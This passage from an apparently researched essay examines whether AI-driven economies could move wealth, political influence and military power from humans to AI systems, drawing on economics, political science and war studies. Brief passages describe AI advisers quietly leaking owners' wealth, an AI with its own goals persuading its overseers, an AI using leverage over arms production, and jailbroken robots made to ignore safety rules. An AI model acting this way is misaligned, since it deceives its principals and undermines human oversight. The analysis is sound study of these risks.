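Governments could instead acquire company shares, which keep paying dividends wherever the company moves. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI and robots that could do most human jobs), Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital. A universal basic income gives people cash but little control. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder on their behalf, and universal basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens.

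Giving shares to citizens spreads wealth among humans, but it doesn't by itself stop wealth from passing to AI. It would work like T in the model if AI-owned companies also had to contribute. Growiec and colleagues describe roughly this kind of proposal, in which large firms must transfer part of their market value to a public fund. They also say that people shouldn't be able to sell their holdings. Without that restriction, anyone who sold shares to an AI and spent the money would permanently lower the human share.

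Shareholders with votes would still know less than managers. Trammell and Ho float the drastic remedy of fitting some machines with a switch that lets their individual owner turn them off. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. It would at least address Millidge's worry about control, which a larger dividend wouldn't.

### The case that today's owners would gain

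The economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel expect today's capital to become more important. They argue that people who are rich when AI replaces labour, or their heirs, could eventually own nearly everything.

Until now, the return on capital has tended to fall as owners accumulate more of it. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so when owners buy more hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. If robots don't need workers, owners can keep adding them without lowering the returns by much, so whoever saves the most keeps getting richer relative to everyone else.

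Investors would also find it easier to buy talent. Today an investor can have trouble finding a brilliant engineer, and the engineer may turn down the job because she would rather work on something else. If the engineer is software, the investor can run as many copies as the budget allows.

Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge most sharply about newcomers. A founder with little money can now become rich by taking business from established companies, which is a large part of why old fortunes shrink as a share of total wealth. Trammell and Patel expect that to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that investors own and leave to their children. New companies would then make existing owners richer instead of reducing their share.

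This argument is persuasive if humans own the AI entrepreneurs. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel never defend this assumption. If the law lets AI systems own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the highest returns would go to AIs whose task is to earn them. Trammell and Patel support him when they say that the future belongs to those who start out rich, save patiently, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves to keep doing so. An AI with its own assets might meet all of these conditions except the first better than any family could.

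Most of the disagreement is therefore about L, the leak rate. Trammell and Patel in effect set it to zero, while Millidge assumes it is well above zero. Both could be right about the economics. The leak rate would depend partly on the law and partly on how faithfully AI systems work for their owners. If people had AI advisers that were loyal and as capable as any rival, they wouldn't be at a disadvantage when choosing new companies or supervising managers, and several of Millidge's arguments would be much weaker. Slightly disloyal advisers might leak wealth for years before anyone noticed.

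Some critics think this debate takes property too much for granted. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that AI will change the world so much that ordinary property relations lose all meaning. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that most economic models of this period are irrelevant or misleading because they adjust a few parameters and leave the structure of society unchanged. The same criticism applies to the arithmetic above, because L and T describe an economy in which legal ownership of an asset still matters.

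In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti gives an example of how legal ownership could stop protecting human owners. States that confiscate businesses usually disrupt production, because the people who ran them leave or stop trying. If AI systems do all the work, and work the same way whoever owns the company, a government at war could replace the shareholders overnight and production would continue. Human owners would then lose their share to the state, even if none of it went to AI.

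### A smaller share of a larger economy

Human living standards can rise even as the human share of the economy falls. With a 50% leak, humans hold only 6% of the economy after ten doublings, but the economy is 1,024 times larger, so they are 58 times richer. In this model, human wealth rises at every doubling as long as L is below 100%. Millidge thinks it plausible that nearly everyone will live in great abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero.

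Zvi would be content with that. He sees no injustice in having a thousand times what he has now while someone else owns a galaxy, provided the political system is stable and he can enjoy his wealth in peace. But he takes seriously the counterargument that enough wealth soon turns into power. Humans who are 58 times richer are far above their pre-AI baseline, but when they bargain with AI systems, they may have much less that those systems need.

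Human wealth would also buy less of anything in fixed supply. If the price of land rose in line with the whole economy, land would cost 1,024 times as much, and humans with 58 times the money could afford only about 6% as much of it as before. This would hurt tenants but not people who already owned their land. The same could happen with energy and minerals, and Growiec and colleagues warn that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet might come into conflict over them. These price rises may come late, however. Trammell and Patel note that the share of income going to natural resources shows few signs of rising, and they think it could stay low for a long time. They still expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

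The average also doesn't show how the wealth is distributed. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. People who start with no wealth would still have none after a 58-fold increase. Someone who lives on wages and owns no capital could become destitute even if humans kept 95% of the wealth, unless other people shared some of it. The tax needed to prevent this could be very small, because the economy would be so large.

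## How far does wealth turn into political power?

A tax on AI wealth could stop the human share of the economy from shrinking, but only if humans kept enough political power to collect it. They would lose that power as AI systems grew richer if wealth reliably brought political power, but historically it hasn't. Rich groups have sometimes got governments to do what they wanted, but wealth hasn't always protected them from governments, which have sometimes taken everything a rich group owned.

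In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish *de jure* power, which the law grants, from *de facto* power, which a group holds by other means. They argue that a group that loses *de jure* power can try to make up for it by spending more on lobbying, bribery or armed gangs. After the American Civil War, for example, formerly enslaved men gained the right to vote, but white elites in the South used violence and fraud, and later new laws, to stop most of them from voting.

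### Why the rich gave the poor the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, deals with people who gained political power without having much money. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. The paper argues that the rich elite gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it because it feared a revolution and because nobody would have trusted a promise to share the wealth later.

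Here is an example with invented numbers that fit the model's assumptions. Each poor person gets 1 unit of income a year if the elite share nothing, and 2.2 in a democracy, where the poor majority sets the taxes. A revolution would destroy 60% of the country's capital, but the poor would keep the rest and get 2 each. It can succeed only in a year of unrest. In such a year the elite can buy off the poor by raising their income to 2.2 each, but they stop paying once the unrest ends.

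Suppose unrest comes one year in ten, and people value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. The handouts then bring the poor an average of about 1.2 a year, well below the 2 they would get from a revolution, so the elite have to give them the vote to prevent one. If unrest comes nine years in ten, the average is about 2.1, and the elite can stay in power by paying. A consistently strong movement can therefore end up with welfare payments instead of the vote that a briefly strong movement would have won. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and an early welfare state, had no real democracy until 1919.

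There is good evidence that British politicians extended the vote because they feared revolution. Earl Grey, who introduced the first voting reform in 1831 after two decades of riots, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park. Some historians argue instead that politicians were competing for the new voters' support. But the Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election, and they had added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where most of their support was.

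Fear of revolution probably explains some extensions of the vote much better than others. Acemoglu and Robinson base most of their case on four European countries, and they concede that the American evidence is more mixed. They also accept that changing values probably explain why women got the vote in Britain.

The British poor had little money, but they were numerous and could cause disorder. AI workers might instead have money but no vote and no means of using force, so it matters how much political power money can bring on its own.

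### When merchants could challenge kings

*The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) studies what happened when one group suddenly became much richer. After 1500, trade with the Americas, Africa and Asia enriched merchants in Britain, the Netherlands, France, Spain and Portugal. The paper scores how tightly institutions limited each European ruler between 1300 and 1850, on a scale from 1 to 7, and tests whether the effects of Atlantic trade depended on a country's initial institutions.

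"The Rise of Europe" (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) finds that profits from Atlantic trade gave merchants political power where rulers already faced significant checks. In Britain and the Netherlands, merchants used their new money to win tighter limits on royal power and more secure property. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled much of the trade and took a large part of the profits, so merchants never became a serious rival to it. The profits were small compared with national income, but they mattered because they went to a fairly small group of people who wanted political change and could afford to pay for it.

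The comparison depends on only five Atlantic trading countries, which differed in many other ways. An essay from Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, suggests that constitutional government in England would probably have survived without the Atlantic trade. It also suggests that if the Tudors had kept the throne, the trade probably wouldn't have stopped them from becoming absolute monarchs. If so, the merchants' money mattered less than the quality of the kings they opposed.

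An AI business would be in much the same position as a Spanish merchant if the government could switch off its servers and withdraw its licence. A company protected by independent courts would be closer to an English merchant. Human owners want strong property rights so that nobody can take their share of the AI economy, but if AI systems came to control companies, the same rights would help those systems turn wealth into influence.

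### What money buys in American politics

Modern evidence on whether the rich get the policies they want comes mostly from the United States. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated support among people with a middle income and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change and whether the government made it within four years.

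Gilens and Page put the preferences of affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups into one statistical model. The preferences of the affluent and of interest groups predicted policy, while those of middle-income people had almost no effect. The government made a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

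Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, but other political scientists soon raised objections. Middle-income and affluent Americans agree about most things, and their levels of support had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion influenced policy. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the method was likely to underestimate the influence of people in the middle by a wide margin. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of the two groups wanted different outcomes on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and the middle on 47%.

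A lead of 53 to 47 falls far short of oligarchy. But counting majorities gives mild and strong preferences the same weight, so it may miss some of what Gilens and Page detected. People at the 90th income percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, whose opinions may be a poor guide to what billionaires want. The data support the claim that affluent Americans have somewhat more influence than others, but they provide very little evidence about what an owner with a trillion dollars could do.

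*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines why people spend so much less on politics than we would expect if money could buy policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion. A company that could buy even a tiny part of that budget with campaign contributions should have given as much as the law allowed, but most companies gave far less or nothing at all.

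Most of the campaign money came from individuals, who typically gave small amounts. Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed how members of Congress voted. In roughly three quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. They concluded that people give to campaigns mostly to take part in politics, as they might by going to a rally, rather than as an investment.

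This is decent evidence that contributions alone don't buy many votes in Congress. But companies have other ways to influence politicians, such as lobbying, offering jobs to former officials and threatening to move a factory. American campaign finance has also changed since 2003. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising, as long as they acted independently of the candidates. In the 2024 elections Elon Musk alone spent more than $250 million, about a twelfth of total campaign spending in 2000, without adjusting for inflation.

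An AI couldn't vote, but under the same rules a company it ran could buy advertisements and hire lobbyists, and voters might not know that no human had chosen the message. If Ansolabehere and his co-authors are right, the advertisements would achieve less than most people fear.

### Three rich groups that lost their property

Some rich groups couldn't even use their money to protect themselves. The three examples below help explain why this happens, but they can't show how often, because all three are groups that failed.

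The Knights Templar were a Catholic military order that owned estates across Europe and acted as bankers to kings. They answered only to the pope and had castles and soldiers. On 13 October 1307, Philip IV of France, who was short of money and in debt to them, had the Templars in his kingdom arrested on charges of heresy. His officials obtained confessions under torture. Pope Clement V protested at first but dissolved the order in 1312 and gave most of its property to another order, the Hospitallers.

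The Templars had armed force and legal privileges, but neither protected them when Philip moved against them. Their soldiers were mostly in the eastern Mediterranean, while Philip's were in France, where much of their property was. Their legal protection depended on a pope who was unwilling to stand up to Philip.

Wealth did not protect Uganda's Asian minority from expulsion. They made up about 1% of the population and by common estimates received about a fifth of the national income, mainly from trade and industry. In August 1972 the military ruler Idi Amin ordered them to leave within 90 days. Tens of thousands left, including many who were Ugandan citizens or had tried to prove they were. Amin's government gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters, who often ran them badly, and the economy shrank.

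The Asian business owners could impose losses on Uganda only by leaving, which was what Amin wanted. The country suffered badly without them, so economic theory would predict that they had a lot of leverage. But most of the harm fell on other Ugandans, and Amin controlled the army and didn't have to face an election. The lesson for AI is that being hard to replace protects a group only if the people who make the decision care about what they would lose.

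Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man. He funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities then demanded more than $27 billion from the company. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing business to an unknown firm for $9.35 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion in damages, which Russia refused to pay.

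Khodorkovsky had legal title, foreign investors and excellent lawyers, but Russian courts wouldn't rule against the Kremlin on something it cared about. Many Russians also thought the oligarchs had acquired their companies unfairly in the 1990s, so few people were willing to defend him. AI systems that had recently become rich might be just as unpopular.

In each case, the ruler controlled the armed men where the assets were, and no court or other institution was both able and willing to stop him. A state that wanted to seize an AI's data centre would have the same advantage. It might also lose less from the seizure than Amin did, since AI systems, unlike Uganda's shopkeepers, might keep working for whoever took over. But an AI with money and copies of itself in several countries would be harder to dispossess than a merchant with one shop in Kampala.

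### What if states stopped needing their citizens?

Citizens also have some power over the state because it needs their work and taxes. AI labour could take that power away even if no AI became rich.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on citizens as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A country that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator had to worry about strikes and officials who quietly failed to carry out orders.

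If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies funded most government spending, a government that neglected education or restricted protest would no longer lose much revenue, even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states toward relying on AI instead of people, even if no AI seeks power. A government that insisted on human officials, for example, would be slower than its rivals and under pressure to replace them.

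They also see a problem with relying on the state to share out the wealth. People living on a basic income funded by AI profits would depend on the government, while the government would depend much less on them. A tax that protected the human share of wealth could therefore leave individual humans with less leverage over the state. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) doubts that people would get a basic income at all, because an elite that no longer needed workers would have no incentive to pay for one. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic.

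Acemoglu and Robinson's model partly supports these fears. In the model, the elite share their wealth only because a revolution would be worse for them. If AI-controlled police could make revolution hopeless, the elite would no longer need to offer handouts or elections. They would still depend on soldiers being willing to obey, unless machines replaced the soldiers too.

But people in today's democracies already have the vote, and the model assumes that no one can take it away. Astral Codex Ten also expects existing democracies to last for at least a while after the economic reasons for them have gone. Voters who tolerate billionaires today because capitalism produces growth might tax them much more heavily once AI does all the work. This is plausible, but people can lose the vote. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million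 men with new restrictions in 1850.

The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If AI stopped short of replacing nurses, electricians or police officers, states would still need millions of workers, who could still go on strike.

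### Evidence from oil states

States that live off oil are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example, calling them "rentier states". A government funded by oil doesn't have to tax its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and of rich families.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and several other differences. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for democracy. Oil governments also spent more on their security forces, which could have the same effect.

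Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A country might also depend on oil because it was badly governed and had failed to develop other industries. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They also compared these countries with neighbours that had few resources. They generally found no harm to democracy, and in some tests resources seemed to help.

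Haber and Menaldo's method deals better with lasting differences between countries, but Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross argued in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that averaging over such a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments nationalised the industry or demanded a far larger share. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after this change, but not before it.

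This reading seems the most convincing, although it depends on a few decades of data and one wave of nationalisations. If it is right, AI would most endanger democracy where its profits went straight to the government, especially one that was not already democratic. A sovereign wealth fund that owned most AI companies would pose this danger unless citizens had real control over it, which is a reason to prefer schemes that give shares directly to citizens.

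Research on oil wealth is more informative about why dictatorships survive than about whether established democracies would decay. Norway became rich from oil after it had built strong democratic institutions, and it has kept them. But Norwegians still work and pay a lot of tax, so Norway is only a partial test.

The comparison with oil could understate the danger of AI or overstate it. Oil states can hire foreign workers, but they still need people to run their ministries and guard their palaces, and those people can refuse to cooperate. If AI filled those jobs, governments would depend on their citizens less than any oil state does today. But oil states control their oil, whereas the profits from AI may go to private companies that operate in many countries. Governments might then depend on those companies.

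### Influence that needs no wealth

Carvalho describes how dependence on AI companies could give them power that has little to do with their political spending. If hospitals, banks and power grids all ran on a few companies' systems, those companies could threaten to cut off a whole country, much as a trade union can threaten a general strike. He adds that this power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. A government that could switch to another supplier within a week would have little to fear from such a threat.

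Politicians may also ask AI systems for advice. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians relying on AI much more heavily, to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. An AI adviser wouldn't need money or a vote to influence politics. Politicians can reject its advice, but those who have no other way to check it will probably do so less and less often.

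There is much better evidence on whether AI can change ordinary people's minds than on how much an adviser influences a prime minister, which is hard to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the United Kingdom and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

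The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
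| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' own message length and writing speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

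The AI therefore seems to have won mainly because it supplied more information. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a professional fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI.

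These effects are large for a short conversation, but most of the change didn't last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they hadn't preregistered. Among those who answered the opinion questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

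The participants were also paid to chat with a stranger, and conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the strangers in the experiments. Nobody knows whether an AI would be as persuasive face to face, or when more than £1 was at stake. The experiments therefore don't show that AI could swing an election by 13 points.

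A lasting shift of 2 points could still decide a close election if it affected votes as well as opinions. People who use a chatbot every day might also have hundreds of conversations with it rather than one. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects would build up or wear off with repetition, which seems the most important open question.

Hackenburg and colleagues are also unsure who would benefit from persuasive AI. It could help a small charity compete with richer rivals if it were cheap, or help governments and large companies if the best systems were expensive. Even if everyone had access to the same systems, developers could decide which positions their models would argue for. Each of these outcomes would shift power among humans. An AI with goals of its own could also use persuasion to pursue them, and they warn that it might influence the people whose job is to check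 it. Such an AI would have to persuade only a few people, and it might talk to them every working day.

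## Would economic weight give AI labour military power?

The Templars, Uganda's Asian business owners and the shareholders of Yukos all lost their property to rulers who had more armed men in the right place. AI systems that controlled a lot of wealth could lose it the same way unless they could turn some of it into armed force.

States turn economic weight into military power by taxing their economies to pay for armies. Soldiers from rich countries tend to outfight soldiers from poor ones, but the side with far more people and troops loses surprisingly often. Turning money into force is much harder for anyone who isn't a state, so AI systems are more likely to gain military power from governments giving them military work than from buying weapons.

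### Do rich countries win their battles?

Political scientists often measure a country's military power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. It combines six quantities: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. To compare two countries, researchers divide one country's score by the sum of both scores, which gives the capability ratio.

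Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts how military disputes end barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. This suggests that the six quantities contain information about strength and that the standard formula leaves most of it unused. The new score can still make many wrong predictions, because the original improvement was so small.

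Counting steel and soldiers also leaves out how good the soldiers are. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, tried to explain why some armies fight better than others, using a set of 381 battles from Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. Biddle and Long thought democracies did well in war because they had better-educated soldiers, less friction between politicians and generals, and a Western culture.

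For each battle, Beckley divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's and tested which differences between the two sides predicted that ratio. Income per person predicted it, and once he allowed for income, education and most of the cultural differences no longer had a detectable effect.

Beckley's estimate implies a large effect. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, an attacker four times as rich per person as the defender would suffer about 43% fewer casualties for each one it inflicted than an attacker only as rich as the defender.

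Beckley attributes this to equipment and skill. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tank rounds went through Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from up to 3,700 metres away, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage the American tanks. Rich countries can also afford to let their soldiers practise. Engines in the Soviet T-62 tank reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, and the Soviet army took its weapons out only for special exercises once or twice a year.

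Higher military spending doesn't fix this quickly. In the mid-1930s Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. But it had little modern industry, and it entered the Second World War with biplanes half as fast as Allied aircraft. Beckley concludes that military effectiveness "cannot be bought; it must be developed". In his fullest test, military spending per soldier made no detectable difference once he allowed for income per person.

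If he is right, an AI with a lot of money but no industry would get little military power for its money by buying weapons. AI systems that already ran factories would be better placed to gain it. Italy was short of engineers, technicians and managers, and AI labour might one day supply all of those.

Beckley's evidence is good, but his conclusion is stronger than it supports. Adding income per person raised the share of the variation his model explained from 42% to 46%, leaving more than half unexplained. When he measured development by steel production or energy use instead, and kept the cultural differences in the model, development no longer had a significant effect, while some of the cultural differences did again. Many of the battles come from the same few wars, especially the two world wars and the wars between Israel and its neighbours, although he found a similar pattern in a separate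 set of wars between pairs of countries that excluded the world wars and the Arab-Israeli wars.

### Counting what is left over

A skilled army can still lose to a much bigger one. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but even then the Finns could lose if they were outnumbered by more than ten to one.

A measure of power therefore has to include both size and wealth per person. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley argues that gross figures such as GDP and population mislead because they ignore a country's liabilities. A large, poor country uses much of what it produces to feed and govern its own people. Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person to get a rough measure of what remains.

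In 1850, according to figures in Beckley's earlier paper, India's GDP was twice Britain's, but Britain's income per person was four times India's. India was therefore twice as strong as Britain if measured by GDP alone, but half as strong if GDP is multiplied by income per person. The second measure fits much better with the fact that Britain was ruling India.

The formula is still rather arbitrary, because no theory of war implies the exact relationship it uses. Doubling a country's population, with the same income per person, doubles the score, but doubling everyone's income quadruples it.

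A more direct approach is to subtract what people need to stay alive. *The Balance of Power and War* describes one such measure, "surplus domestic product", which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It is GDP minus the spending needed to keep the population at subsistence or, in their phrase, "bread before guns or butter".

By this measure, an economy run by AI could have more military potential than a human economy of the same size, because it would have few people to feed. Suppose each economy produces 100 units. The human one needs 60 for subsistence and has 40 left. The AI one needs 20 for electricity and spare parts and has 80 left, so it could spend twice as much on weapons. These numbers are invented, and AI systems that used a lot of energy might have the larger upkeep.

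### Why the weaker side often wins

An army also has to use its weapons well. In *Military Power*, Biddle (2006) argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that massed soldiers moving in the open can't survive. Armies that survive use what he calls the modern system. They spread out, hide, and move in small independent units while other units fire to keep the enemy under cover. They also keep reserves and defend in depth, so that one breakthrough doesn't lose the battle.

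Biddle thinks superior numbers help little without these methods, because the troops die before their numbers can make a difference. Many armies can't adopt the methods because they are complicated and involve painful political and social trade-offs. He therefore considers economic, demographic and industrial strength poor indicators of real military power.

Forecasts made before the 1991 Gulf War support Biddle's complaint about counting equipment. He reports that even the closest forecast of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, and most were more than ten times too high. He also tested his theory on three campaigns that, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British one in Normandy in 1944, and the Gulf War itself. His theory did better than those explanations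 in all three campaigns, and in statistical tests and computer simulations.

Beckley fairly objects to part of this, because Biddle tested whether measures of a country's total resources predicted casualty ratios, which reflect how well an army fights rather than how big it is. Having more soldiers shouldn't by itself make a country fight better, soldier for soldier. Beckley's own results suggest that income per person is a better measure to test. Both might be right, since richer countries may find it easier to train an army in Biddle's methods.

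Even a large advantage in resources does not guarantee victory. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. A side counted as strong if its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces was at least ten times the other side's. The weak side won 28.5% of these wars, and its share of wins rose over time.

| Period | Number of wars | Share won by the weak side |
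|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguin-Toft explains the results by strategy. The strong side usually wins when both sides fight in a similar way, but the weak side has the advantage when they fight in opposite ways, as when guerrillas avoid the set-piece battles that a regular army wants.

These figures are weaker evidence about wealth than they seem, because Arreguin-Toft's definition of strength contains no measure of income. Any count of wars is also biased because, as Beckley points out, countries that expect to lose tend to give in without fighting. The table therefore leaves out cases in which a strong country got what it wanted by threats, and the wars it includes are disproportionately ones in which the weaker side had some other advantage, such as greater determination.

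Guerrilla resistance might work less well against an AI-controlled army than it has against human ones. Guerrillas have sometimes defeated occupying armies, but often by killing enough soldiers that people in the occupying country wanted to leave. An occupier that used drones would lose machines instead of soldiers, and might be willing to keep fighting for much longer.

### Turning money into force without a state

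The countries in these studies already had territory, legal authority, arms factories or allies who would supply them, and soldiers who mostly obeyed. A company or an AI with only money would have to get all of these elsewhere.

A private buyer would struggle to buy tanks and missiles, because their manufacturers sell mainly to governments and usually need a licence to export. The buyer could build a factory instead, but neighbours would notice it, and it would need explosives and other materials that governments control. The weapons would also need a base on some state's territory. Without that state's permission, the police could arrest the staff and the banks could freeze the accounts.

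The people operating the weapons are another problem, because someone who fights only for money may stop if the pay stops or someone else offers more. An AI might avoid this by using robots, if it could obtain and maintain them.

Russia's Wagner Group was more powerful than most private armies, with tens of thousands of fighters in Ukraine and a rich founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. But the Russian state supplied much of what it needed. Vladimir Putin said the government had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin complained for months that the defence ministry was withholding ammunition. In June 2023 his men took over a military headquarters in southern Russia and drove towards Moscow. They turned back within a day, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

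A rich owner without an army can also affect a war by controlling something that armed forces depend on. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a request to switch on coverage near Crimea, which Ukraine needed for a drone attack on the Russian fleet.

An AI that ran a similar network could have similar leverage if nobody could overrule it in time. This seems more realistic than an AI with its own army. Governments already want better logistics, drones, intelligence and cyber tools, and are willing to pay for them. If AI labour supplied these, it would work inside an organisation that already had territory, legal authority and weapons.

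### Arms production and logistics

Beckley stresses that an army's weapons need extensive support from mechanics, spare parts and transport. Poor countries can often buy modern aircraft but can't keep them flying. AI labour could make a big difference by scheduling repairs, predicting shortages and running automated factories. Civilian companies do similar work, so the same systems could probably do both jobs.

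At present humans decide what to build and where to send it. In the United States, Congress approves the money, officials sign the contracts and officers allocate the supplies. An AI that prepared all the plans could still have a lot of influence over those decisions, like the agents whose contracts the freight company's managers can't read. Today's agents, one of which ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café, are far too unreliable for a brigade to depend on.

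Cheap drones may make production more important, and may also weaken the link Beckley found between economic development and fighting power. The battles he studied ended in the 1980s, so they can't show whether that link holds in drone warfare. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, many in small workshops, and a drone costing a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank costing millions. The workshops still depended heavily on imported parts, especially from China, and anyone who automated them would depend on the same imports.

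An AI running an arms plant could delay deliveries or send parts to the wrong place, and threatening to do so might give it some leverage in a negotiation. Running the plant would not be enough for it to use the weapons itself, because it would also have to get them out of the plant and operate them.

### Robots and drones

AI labour would replace soldiers most directly by operating weapons. In *Embodied AI*, a paper mainly about civilian robots, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note that companies and armies have already designed and deployed AI-controlled drones to kill. They add that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

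Drones described as "AI-controlled" vary in how much they do without a human. In Ukraine, a human pilot typically chooses the target, and on some drones software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has decided to attack, but can't call the drone back once the link is gone. A fully autonomous drone could search an area and pick its own targets.

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this by choosing the area and the type of target and leaving the rest to the machine. The commander would still legally make the final decision, but earlier and with less information.

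Robots also have weaknesses that soldiers don't. Researchers have used carefully worded prompts to get robots that run on language models to ignore their safety rules. Perlo and colleagues warn that attackers could use such methods to make a robot detonate explosives or run into people. An army that relied on these robots would have to guard against outsiders giving them orders. Robots trained in simulations also often behave differently in the real world.

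### Advising and commanding

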